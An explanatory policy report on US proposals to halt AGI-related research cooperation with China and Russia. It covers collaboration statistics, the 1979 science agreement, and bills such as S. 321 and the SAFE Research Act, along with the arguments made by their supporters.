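# Halting research cooperation with China and Russia on technology that could lead to AGI: the proposals and their feasibility

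## What counts as cooperation on AGI-enabling research, and how much of it exists?

The United States and China publish more research on artificial intelligence (AI) than any other two countries, and their scientists wrote a rising number of papers together from 2000 to about 2020. Some US lawmakers and security analysts now want the United States and its allies to end joint work involving technology that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some of them would cut off Russia too. The broadest version, a full halt, bans all joint research and knowledge transfer with a country in a given field. A list-based restriction bans work only with named institutions and still allows work with others in the same country.

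A halt is one-sided because one government and its partners cut ties while the rival can continue its own research. An agreed pause in development would commit both sides to stop building more capable systems. Chip export controls restrict hardware sales rather than contact between scientists, though they also cover some of the know-how behind the chips.

### What the terms mean

AGI means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. AGI-enabling research is research that could bring such a system closer, such as work on training methods, model design, chips or large-scale computing. No law defines AGI-enabling research, and a neat legal definition seems hard to write. In 2017, a team at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design, as a better way to translate text. It became the basis of nearly every large language model, but a reviewer reading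 the paper at the time would have had no good reason to classify it as AGI-enabling.

Even the definition of AI research varies by source. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, starts with subject codes and then runs an algorithm on other characteristics of each article, according to a note to its *International collaboration on AI articles, by selected country*. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses the papers that the open database OpenAlex files under "Artificial Intelligence", just under two million for 1990 to 2021. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use 1.4 million papers from another database, the Web of Science, for 2000 to 2025. The dataset behind *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* contains five million. Different years and databases explain part of this more than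 threefold gap, but it is still large for a category that a ban would have to define. Chip research needs its own definition, and NCSES's *Technical Appendix* describes a separate classification for semiconductor papers.

The available figures therefore cover AI papers in general. They include much work with no bearing on AGI, such as software that detects crop disease, and leave out the research that companies choose not to publish, which may well matter most.

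### How knowledge crosses the border

Codified knowledge is written down in papers, code or model files, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on mainly by working together. A paper about training a large model may include the design, the mix of data and the main settings. It will seldom include which odd patterns in the training curves mean that a run is about to fail, or which ideas the team tried and dropped. Someone who has worked on several runs knows these things but may never have thought to write them down. The difference matters for a halt because a government can refuse a visa to a person who has tacit knowledge, but it can't recall a file that has already been published.

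Sharing code and models is the purest case of codified transfer, since it requires no contact between researchers. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models, so anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* looked at the papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the leading annual machine learning conference. It found that Llama was a key element in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and that Qwen appeared in 63 with authors at American ones.

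Co-authoring a paper produces codified knowledge, but during the months of writing, the co-authors also learn a good deal from each other that the paper doesn't include. WIRED found that 141 papers at the same conference had authors in both countries.

Conferences also mix the two, through published proceedings and informal conversation, and they are easy to disrupt. On March 23, 2026, the San Diego foundation that organises NeurIPS published a handbook linking to a broad US database of sanctioned organisations, which appeared to bar dozens of Chinese companies and institutions. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the foundation reversed the rule after four days and blamed a misunderstanding with its legal team. By then, the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential professional body, had withdrawn its funding for scientists who wanted to attend.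 Even after the foundation apologised, the association refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing researchers' work.

Tacit knowledge moves mostly through people who share a workplace, such as a joint research institute. The US-China Clean Energy Research Center, a ten-year programme that the two governments set up in 2009, involved more than 1,000 participants from American universities, national laboratories and companies. It did not work on AI, but the complaints about it resemble those made in the AI debate. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) reports that some US firms said the centre had ignored concerns about sharing foundational American intellectual property and had helped China gain an edge in areas such as electric vehicles.

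Students and employees are a far larger channel. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 124,350 Chinese graduate students were in the United States in 2023, a quarter of all foreign graduate students there, compared with a reported 469 American students in China. Many of the Chinese students stay to work. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese article that draws on The Economist, reports that about 35% of researchers at American AI institutions are Chinese, as are half of those in Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory.

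Cooperation also takes place in company laboratories abroad. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of leading AI conferences, found that Microsoft Research Asia, whose main site is in Beijing, wrote more papers with universities than any other company, with 612. Eight of the ten universities and academies with the most papers co-written with companies are Chinese. Much of this collaboration involves an American company training and working alongside Chinese scientists in China, which is about as direct a way to pass on tacit knowledge as exists.

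Government agreements transfer little knowledge directly. They set the terms for cooperation and signal official approval. The main agreement between the United States and China dates from 1979.

### Counting joint papers

Nearly all the statistics on cooperation are counts of co-authored papers, because papers, unlike conversations, list the participants' addresses. The usual method assigns each author to the country of the institution where they worked at the time. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes figures from Georgetown University, states that country of origin is not considered. A paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and a colleague at MIT therefore counts as purely American, and a paper by Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and Tsinghua University can count as purely Chinese. The counts thus largely leave out researchers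 working abroad and companies' foreign laboratories, two of the best channels for passing on tacit knowledge.

Counts also differ in how they weight each paper. Whole counting treats a paper with nine American authors and one Chinese author as one joint paper, while fractional counting credits nine tenths of it to the United States and one tenth to China. NCSES uses whole counts for collaboration and fractional counts for national output, and warns against comparing the two directly. Its data exclude working papers, while Georgetown's include both working papers and preprints, the drafts that AI researchers typically post online before a journal or conference accepts them.

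Joint US-China work on AI grew quickly through the 2010s. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counted 9,660 joint papers in 2021, five times the 2010 figure. The next busiest pair, the United States and Britain, produced 3,560. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that Stanford's next edition put the growth over the same years at about fourfold, and the rise from 2020 to 2021 at only 2.1%, the smallest annual increase since 2010.

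US-China collaboration on AI seems to have peaked somewhere between 2019 and 2021, though sources disagree on the year. Marina Zhang, who led a study of 1.4 million papers, told The Wire China that the partnership peaked in 2019. Zhang and colleagues describe 2017 to 2021 as the high point of collaboration and the years since 2022 as a "strategic bifurcation". But ETO, the Georgetown observatory that tracks emerging technology, found that joint AI papers were still rising slightly in 2021. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in which papers each database includes.

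A wider dataset from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), covering more than seven million papers in 74 critical technologies, also shows a peak in 2019. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations in these fields involved US scientists. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* now puts the share at just over a quarter, though the United States is still China's largest single partner.

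The most recent count comes from WIRED, which found 134 joint papers out of 4,497 at NeurIPS in 2024 and 141 out of 5,290 in 2025. WIRED called this "fairly constant", which is true of the number of papers, though their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. The reporter used an AI coding tool to search the author lists and checked as many of the results as possible by hand, so the counts may be slightly off. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China of having seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. A researcher could easily form that impression when only about 3% of papers are joint, but 141 papers at the field's leading conference is still a substantial amount of research to halt.

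### Drift, growth or policy?

ASPI attributes the decline at least partly to government policy, especially the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and prosecuted academics over undisclosed Chinese ties. If so, restrictions short of a ban have already achieved part of what a halt would, but the evidence that policy contributed to the decline is weaker than it appears from the graphs.

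One problem is that China's own research has grown, from under 5% of the world's AI publications in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). When a country's researchers have many more potential partners at home, the foreign share of its papers falls even if nobody cuts ties. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes this argument by comparing fields. Between 2018 and 2022, the internationally co-authored share of Chinese papers fell in all 20 subject categories examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and by 17.3 in psychology. Restrictions aimed at sensitive technology should have reduced the share more in engineering than in psychology.

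ASPI tries to correct for growth with a measure it calls collaboration intensity:

I = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

Here C is the weighted volume of joint papers and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total research outputs. The correction stops a general boom in publishing from hiding a decline in cooperation, but it also means that China's growth can lower the result without any government action. If Chinese output doubles while joint papers and American output stay the same, I falls by 29%. The uncorrected volume of joint work, which also began to fall after 2019, is better evidence for ASPI's reading, because growth in Chinese research would not reduce it unless Chinese scientists replaced foreign partners with domestic ones. However, the Covid-19 pandemic began just after the peak and may explain part of the decline. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*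 notes that exchange between the two countries dropped dramatically during the pandemic.

Gallo and colleagues deal with the growth problem differently. Raw counts of joint papers are a poor measure of how close two countries are. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52, yet France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's joint papers and only about 5% of Italy's. So for each year they generate random networks in which every country keeps, on average, its actual number of foreign partners and its actual total of joint papers. They then measure how many standard deviations the real number of papers between two countries is from the number in the random networks. The calculation excludes purely domestic papers, so a boom in Chinese research at home cannot directly affect the result.

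On this measure, the United States and China have collaborated less than expected since the 2000s, by an increasingly significant margin. The number of joint papers rose over the same period, but more slowly than the two countries' other international ties would predict. The same is true of how often each cites the other. This drift began long before 2018, so no policy of the past decade can have started it. Recent policies may have made it worse, but the collaboration data end in 2021, which is too early to tell.

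Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* summarises a report by the data company Digital Science, which found that China is the strongest AI research collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union, but now needs collaboration less than any of them.

Cooperation with Russia is much smaller and poorly measured. The WIRED and ASPI counts cover only collaborations that include China, so neither gives a figure for US-Russian research. Gallo and colleagues place Russia among the countries whose AI research was converging with China's up to 2021, before Western governments and universities broke off most ties with Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. ASPI ranks Russia only 22nd among China's partners in critical technologies by collaboration intensity. A ban on joint AI research with Russia would probably interrupt few projects.

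### The 1979 agreement and its renewal

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China science and technology agreement on January 31, 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. The agreement, reproduced in full in USC's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*, covers agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences, engineering and any other field the two sides agree on. It provides for exchanges of scholars and students, joint research and conferences, and commits both governments to encourage contacts between universities as well as between agencies. The Congressional Research Service describes it as an umbrella agreement, with an estimated 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements under it, most of them with the US departments responsible for agriculture, energy and health.

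The United States and China used to renew their Science and Technology Agreement roughly every five years. In August 2023, as members of Congress argued that China had exploited the agreement for military ends, the two governments extended it for only six months. They then extended it for another six months, and it lapsed on August 27, 2024. On December 13, they signed an amended version that runs for five years from the date of the lapse.

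The amended US-China science and technology agreement does not cover AI. US officials said that it excludes "critical or emerging technologies", according to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*. The Watch's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*, which carries an Associated Press story, lists AI and quantum computing among them. The Chinese state magazine Beijing Review lists the same two and semiconductors, so the two governments appear to interpret the exclusion the same way. The agreement still covers basic research on subjects such as weather, oceans, geology, influenza and air quality. The State Department reviews each proposed project before a wider process led by the White House reviews it again.

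The new text also no longer covers universities and companies, only work between governments. How much this changes in practice is uncertain. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that US officials had always taken the agreement to govern only the government's own work, while Beijing had read it as support for all scientific cooperation. *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), on the legal blog China IPR, describes the change as a loss for private participants, who are often more exposed than officials when political relations worsen. It calls the revised agreement "a narrow and weak bridge", but still better than none.

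Leaving AI out of the agreement withdraws official encouragement but does not prohibit any research. American and Chinese professors can still write machine-learning papers together, subject to their grant conditions and to export rules that are separate from the agreement.

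## What have lawmakers proposed to ban?

Most of the bills in Congress would cut federal funding to researchers or universities with certain foreign ties, but the research itself would remain legal with other funding. One bill would make joint AI research with China a federal offence, regardless of who funds it. None of these bills has become law.

### Senator Hawley's bill

US Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, on January 29, 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that caused American technology shares to fall sharply. Hawley's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), presented the bill as a response and described its aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity".

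The central section would add two offences to the federal criminal code. The first would bar a "United States person" from intentionally carrying out AI research or development inside China, or anywhere else if the work is for or with an "entity of concern". The second would bar such a person from intentionally transferring information about AI research to one of these entities, or directly to or from China. Attempting or conspiring to do either, or helping someone else do so, would also be banned. Both offences would cover dealings with Chinese nationals who work for an entity of concern, so an American couldn't avoid the ban by dealing with a Tsinghua professor as a private individual.

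The transfer ban would restrict both what Americans teach Chinese laboratories and what they learn from them. A Stanford professor who gave a talk on training methods in Shanghai would commit the offence, and one who arranged for a Beijing laboratory to send over its unpublished results probably would too.

Each law or bill defines "entity of concern" differently, and the definition in S. 321 is very broad. It includes the Chinese government, the Communist Party, the army, and every school, university, research institute and laboratory organised under Chinese law. It also includes every company that has its legal home, headquarters or main place of business in China, or whose shares trade mainly there. China includes Hong Kong and Macau. Because the definition doesn't depend on a list of named entities or on military ties, it covers a medical-imaging group at the University of Hong Kong as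 fully as a weapons laboratory.

The ban would bind American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as American companies, universities and research institutes and anything they control. It would therefore cover American companies' laboratories abroad, and Microsoft Research Asia would have to stop its AI work in Beijing. An American citizen who teaches machine learning at a Chinese university would have to give up either the research or the job. The ban would also extend beyond frontier models, because the bill's definition of AI covers almost any software that helps make a decision.

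### What a violation would cost

An organisation that broke the research ban would face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual a fine of up to $1 million. Either would also forfeit every licence, contract, subcontract, grant and public benefit awarded by any federal agency, and would then be ineligible for federal grants and loans for five years.

For a large research university, the forfeiture would probably hurt more than the fine. A court could set a small fine for a small offence, but under the text a single violation automatically triggers forfeiture. The government could also sue the offender for punitive damages, three times its own losses and legal costs, and a further civil fine with the same upper limits.

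S. 321 would also expose convicted non-citizens to deportation, by adding the new offences to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies. A conviction for an aggravated felony rules out most ways of avoiding deportation. The ban applies to permanent residents, so a Chinese-born scientist with a green card could lose the right to live in the United States over a paper for which an American co-author would pay a fine.

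The research section contains no prison term. The 20 years in prison that press reports often mention come from a separate section on trade, which would take effect 180 days after enactment. That section would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China and exporting either to China, and its penalties are those of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The two sections overlap. An American who emailed unpublished code to a co-author in Beijing would be transferring research information and probably also exporting technology, so a prosecutor could choose the charge that carries prison. The import ban also seems to cover Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen.

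Another section restricts investment, but less strictly than the bill restricts research. It would bar Americans from owning a stake in or lending to a Chinese AI company only if the company helps the military, develops surveillance or has a part in human rights abuses. The research ban has no such condition, so an American could hold shares in a Chinese company that makes harmless translation software but could not write a paper with its engineers.

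### What the bill leaves out

S. 321 does not mention Russia or AGI. It also sets no threshold of computing power or capability that might stand in for AGI, so the ban would treat crop-disease software the same as the training of a frontier model.

The research ban has no waiver either, so no official could approve a joint project, however useful it was to the United States. The trade section's penalties refer to breaches of a "license", which suggests that Hawley's drafters expected the Commerce Department to issue licenses, but the text contains no rules for granting them.

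The bill makes no exception for published research or research on making AI safe. The word "directly" might protect an American who posts a paper publicly online, since that is not obviously a direct transfer to China, but a court would have to decide. Answering a Tsinghua student's emailed questions about the same paper would be much harder to defend. Unlike the trade and investment sections, the research section has no delayed start date, so it would apply to projects already under way on the day the bill became law.

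The research ban's most important omission is Chinese nationals who work for American employers. A Chinese engineer at Meta does not work for an entity of concern, so American colleagues could keep working with that engineer. The ban would not address the tacit knowledge that such employees gain at work, at least until they took a job with a Chinese employer.

The trade section may still cover some of them. It uses export law's definition of "export", which includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). On that reading, Meta could break the law by showing its training code to its own Chinese staff. This looks more like a drafting error than a plan, since it would be strange to leave these people out of the research ban on purpose and then cover them through a cross-reference. The bill shows other signs of haste.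 Its list of covered hardware includes a "tenor processing unit", presumably a tensor processing unit, and one definition cites the wrong section of the bill.

S. 321 has made no progress since its introduction. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025), a legislative tracking page, lists a single sponsor and no amendments. In September 2026, the advocacy site Modern Action still gave the latest action as the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though Hawley could reintroduce it.

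### The SAFE Research Act

A funding ban came much closer to becoming law. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote the Securing American Funding and Expertise from Adversarial Research Exploitation Act, or SAFE Research Act. In August 2025 he offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes that bill every year, so lawmakers use it to carry proposals that might fail on their own. The text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025).

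The proposal applies to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and to every field of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. No federal agency could fund a researcher if that researcher, or a research collaborator, had an affiliation with a "hostile foreign entity" at the time of application or in the previous five years. Affiliation means "any affiliation, partnership, agreement, other research or teaching relationship", a partly circular definition that excludes very little. Anyone in those countries, or with ties to an institution there, would count as a collaborator if, during the same period, the applicant had written a paper with them, shared a grant with them or supervised them as a graduate student.

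This test reaches well beyond people who work with China. An American chemist who has never dealt with anyone in China could lose federal funding for writing a paper with an Oxford colleague who also holds a visiting chair at a hostile Chinese university.

An institution can qualify as a "hostile foreign entity" without being on any of the twelve US government lists named in the definition. It also qualifies if a rival government has jurisdiction over it and it supports one of several functions, including the development of "critical technologies". China's government has jurisdiction over every university in the country, and most of the larger ones do AI research. For scientists who depend on federal grants, the restriction would therefore bring research cooperation with China close to a full halt.

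Clare Zhang (2025) reported in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* that connections that ended within 90 days of the bill's passage would not count. This grace period would help an American who gave up a visiting professorship in Beijing, but it would do little for one who wrote a paper in 2022 with a full-time Tsinghua professor, because the affiliation in question is the professor's job, which the American can't end.

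The amendment would also bar the Pentagon from funding any university that kept up a partnership with a hostile entity. Researchers could not share unpublished results or "expertise" from a project with such an entity for five years after the award ended, unless the funding agency agreed in writing. The drafters did try to restrict tacit knowledge here, but it is hard to see how a university could honestly certify each year, as the text requires, that none of its scientists had passed on any expertise.

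Unlike S. 321, the SAFE Research Act contains a waiver. A senior agency official could exempt a person or university, case by case, on national security grounds, and would then have to explain the decision to Congress. The penalty would be the loss of federal money, with no fines or criminal offences.

### How the universities fought it

The House passed a defence bill that included the SAFE Research Act in September 2025, largely along party lines. The Senate's version, which passed with support from both parties, omitted the act, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it in the final bill.

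AAU and APLU (2025), two associations of American research universities, asked the negotiators to remove it. They wrote that the definitions would cover any agreement with any university in China and penalise professors for keeping in touch with former students who had gone home because their visas required it. The definitions are slightly narrower than that, since an institution has to be on a list, meet the functional test or take part in a foreign talent recruitment programme. But universities would probably act as if every Chinese university were covered, because a compliance office with hundreds of millions of dollars at risk would make little effort to show that a particular one has nothing to do with critical technologies.

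The associations also argued that agencies were losing the staff who would have to run the new system, and that joint work shows Americans where China is ahead. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist, gave an example in a Science report. His recent paper on quantum spin liquids, an exotic state of matter, relied on computing resources from collaborators in China, some of them former students. In that case the American side was short of computing power, contrary to how supporters of a ban usually describe the exchange.

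Kivelson organised a letter of protest that nearly 800 academics signed. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) says the signers included Nobel laureates. The forum had warned that vague terms would lead to biased enforcement against scientists of Chinese descent, as it believes happened under the China Initiative. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions Congress had written into the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

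Moolenaar replied that such collaborations "empower China's military and exploit research paid for by American taxpayers". According to the Science report, his committee had found 8,800 papers over a decade that came from federally funded research and had Chinese co-authors. The number for 2024 was less than half the 2018 peak, according to the same committee report. A university lobbyist cited the decline as proof that universities were already getting better at vetting co-authors. This is weak proof, because the pandemic and the China Initiative could also have reduced collaboration in those years.

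The final defence bill omitted several provisions that universities opposed, including the SAFE Research Act, as Agarwal (2025) reported in *House Passes FY26 NDAA*. The House approved the bill by 312 votes to 112 on December 10, 2025, and it became law on December 18. However, it extended a much narrower limit on Pentagon funding, tied to the department's own "1286 list" of foreign institutions, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*.

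Moolenaar proposed another bill in May 2026, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act. It would write the Trump administration's existing research security measures into law, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026). Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, had introduced the *Protecting American Research and Talent Act* (2025) the previous September. That bill would deny universities federal grants for fundamental research, the kind scientists ordinarily publish, if they carried it out with certain foreign entities.

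### Branch campuses and foreign money

On April 28, 2026, Senator Rick Scott of Florida introduced two bills that penalise universities rather than individual scientists. Representatives Elise Stefanik, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, joined him in promoting them. Neither text includes a short title, and the sponsors disagree about which name belongs to which bill. Stefanik calls the bill on foreign money the Defending American Research Act and the one on campuses the No Branch Campuses in Hostile Countries Act, according to *Universities face funding threat as lawmakers target schools* (Creitz, 2026). Scott's press release, *Sen. Rick Scott, Reps. Elise Stefanik & Josh Gottheimer Introduce Bipartisan Bills* (2026), reverses the names. Stefanik's version fits the titles better.

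The Defending American Research Act, *S. 4424* (2026), would bar a university from federal research awards for five years if it took money from certain foreign sources for research on a national security or military application. The sources include the governments of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela, Turkey and Qatar, and any entity established under their laws, including private companies such as Alibaba. One professor's contract could disqualify a whole university. The bill lists AI among the relevant fields but does not make clear whether all AI research counts or only research with a military use. If all AI research counts, any AI project with Chinese corporate funding would be too risky for a university to accept. The bill would affect few AI projects if only military research counts, because American universities do little openly military work for Chinese clients.

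The No Branch Campuses in Hostile Countries Act, *S. 4423* (2026), covers the same eight countries. Starting within two years of enactment, a university applying for a federal research award would have to certify that it did not operate a branch campus in any of them. To count as a branch campus, a site must be permanent, award degrees or other credentials, and have its own faculty, budget and power to hire. The bill might not cover some of the best-known American campuses in China. NYU Shanghai, for example, is a joint venture with a Chinese university and has its own legal status in China, so New York University could argue that the campus is not a unit of NYU.

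Neither bill has a waiver, and both would let the Secretary of State add countries. Both would still allow ordinary scientific contact. An American professor could write a paper with a colleague in Beijing or Moscow, for example, as long as no foreign money paid for military or security research.

Both Senate bills went to the Commerce Committee, and the House versions also appear to have stalled. *To amend the Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act* (2026), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists one cosponsor for the campus bill and no action after its introduction.

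A narrower bill from August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, has got further. It passed the House in May 2026 and was waiting for the Senate when Rodriguez (2026) reported on it in *Bill to Defund Universities With CCP Ties Gains Momentum in Congress*. The bill is related to a Senate proposal, also from Scott, to stop Department of Homeland Security grants to universities with ties to Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-backed language and culture centres, or to other entities linked to the Communist Party. Pat Fallon, another Texas Republican, has proposed a similar ban on funding from the 18 US intelligence agencies. Each measure applies to only a small part of the federal research budget.

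### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The next chance to pass a research restriction is the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists technology provisions that include a system for reporting AI incidents and a policy on quantum computers, but no ban on research with China.

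The Senate committee's version would make universities examine their foreign ties more closely without requiring them to end every one. AAU told its members that section 220 would replace a set of overlapping rules with a permanent Pentagon research security programme covering training, the screening of projects and high-risk foreign entities. Any university that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research funding would have to appoint a chief research security officer.

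The full Senate never passed that version. A vote to open debate failed in July, when Democrats objected to the level of spending and to military action against Iran. Staff from both chambers began working on a compromise anyway. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicted no floor action before December and said the bill would probably become law only after negotiators removed or changed some partisan House provisions. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and any bill still pending then will have to start again.

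The table compares the four main proposals as their sponsors introduced them.

| Proposal | Countries | Fields | Who is bound | Penalties | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 321 (Hawley, 2025) | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | AI, very broadly defined | US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and anyone they control | Fines up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals; loss of federal awards; five years without federal aid; civil damages; deportation risk for non-citizens; up to 20 years in prison for illegal import or export | None for research |
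| SAFE Research Act (Moolenaar, 2025) | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | All science, technology, engineering and mathematics | Researchers seeking federal awards; universities seeking Pentagon money | Loss of eligibility for federal funding, for up to five years after a tie ends | Case-by-case waiver; ties ended within 90 days; certain small-business awards |
| Defending American Research Act (S. 4424, 2026) | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela, Turkey, Qatar | National security and military research, with AI, biotechnology and quantum science named | Universities that take money from listed foreign sources | Five years without federal research awards | None |
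| No Branch Campuses in Hostile Countries Act (S. 4423, 2026) | The same eight | All | Universities with a branch campus in a listed country | No federal research awards while the campus operates | None, but up to two years before the rule starts |

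## Why do supporters want a halt?

Supporters of a halt have made their case piecemeal, in committee reports, hearings and press releases. Put together, it has five premises:

1. AGI would give whoever built it first a large military and economic advantage.
2. The United States is ahead.
3. Joint research passes more knowledge to China than it brings back.
4. Ending it would slow China more than it slowed the United States.
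5. No narrower measure would be enough.

A full halt is hard to justify without all five. The House Select Committee on China has gathered most of the evidence about what China gains from joint research, yet it wants to end federal funding for certain projects, not to ban all joint research.

### The prize and the lead

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which the report defined as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, argued in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was "critical" for the United States to be "the first mover". Moolenaar told a June 2025 hearing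 of the Select Committee that whoever leads in AI may well determine "the future balance of power", according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025).

The commission's AGI recommendation covers contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and priority access to supplies, but doesn't mention joint research. Someone could accept all the commission's claims about the value of AGI and conclude only that the United States should spend more.

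It is also uncertain whether China's government is in this race. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to the Select Committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. This weakens the case for urgency, though AGI would be no less valuable to whoever got it.

One argument for a halt is that the United States leads in AI and so should not share its research. President Trump made a similar point in September 2026, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Trump was talking about AI in general, not research collaboration specifically, but a supporter of a halt would apply the same reasoning to joint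 research.

How much a halt would protect the US lead over China depends on what that lead consists of. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the US-China commission's 2026 report found a significant gap in computing power, mainly because of American export controls. A lead that comes from having more chips would partly survive even if the two countries' scientists kept talking. The lead in ideas is less one-sided. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as The Independent reported, put the United States ahead in top models but China ahead in AI publications and patents, so the United States may still have a good deal to learn from China even if it leads overall.

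### Military-civil fusion

Supporters also argue that helping a Chinese university means helping the Chinese military. They cite military-civil fusion, a national strategy of using civilian research, companies and talent to serve the armed forces. The House Select Committee on China's *CCP on the Quad* (2024) links it to Xi's aim of turning the People's Liberation Army (PLA) into a "world class military" by 2049. According to the committee, the strategy applies to every Chinese institution that does research and development.

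In practice some institutions are much closer to the military than others, and the committee sorts universities into four groups:

- The PLA's own universities, such as the National University of Defense Technology.
- The "Seven Sons of National Defense", which belong to the ministry that oversees the defence industry. They spend about half their research budgets on projects with clear military uses, and up to half of their doctoral graduates go on to work in the defence sector.
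- About 60 universities that a state defence-science agency, SASTIND, helps to supervise. Tsinghua and Peking University are among them.
- Civilian universities with defence laboratories or clearance for classified projects. More than 150 universities hold such clearance.

Supporters argue that many results in AI have military uses, and that Chinese law and party control let the state direct any institution. On this view, the PLA can obtain any result that reaches a civilian laboratory in Beijing whenever it wants, whatever the American partner intended. The committee adds that Chinese policies openly encourage scholars abroad to send knowledge home through part-time posts, joint projects and patents filed in China.

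The weak point is the assumption that what is "available" will be "used". Most of China's roughly 3,000 higher education institutions fall outside the committee's four groups. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the groups include several of the universities that American AI researchers are most likely to work with.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay against US technology controls, calls military-civil fusion a largely misunderstood concept and contends that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, "with little or no links to China's military". Even if that is true, it doesn't cover universities, which produce most joint papers. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also clearly wants the technology. The US-China commission's 2026 report found that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI.

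### What the Select Committee counted

To show that American taxpayers were paying for some of this, the committee's staff searched for papers from 2014 to 2024 that acknowledged money from the Pentagon or US intelligence agencies and had an author affiliated with a Chinese institution. They found 8,800 that acknowledged Pentagon money, the figure reported during the fight over the SAFE Research Act, and another 185 that acknowledged intelligence money. The staff classed 695 of the Pentagon papers, about 8%, as work on AI and autonomy, and 2,194 as work on advanced materials. A similar search for the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, found more than 30,000 papers. The total for the whole government seems to exceed 70,000.

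Two later reports by the House Select Committee on China cover June 2023 to June 2025. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) is about the Pentagon, and *Containment Breach* is about the Energy Department, which owns 17 national laboratories.

| Source of support | Period | Joint papers | Papers with defence-linked partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 2014 to 2024 | 8,829 | More than 2,000 |
| Pentagon | June 2023 to June 2025 | About 1,400 | Over 700 |
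| Energy Department | June 2023 to June 2025 | About 4,350 | About 2,200 |

The committee has since examined individual universities. In August 2026, it and another House committee reported 140 joint papers by Harvard researchers, according to *House committees detail Harvard ties with Chinese entities* (Fredly, 2026).

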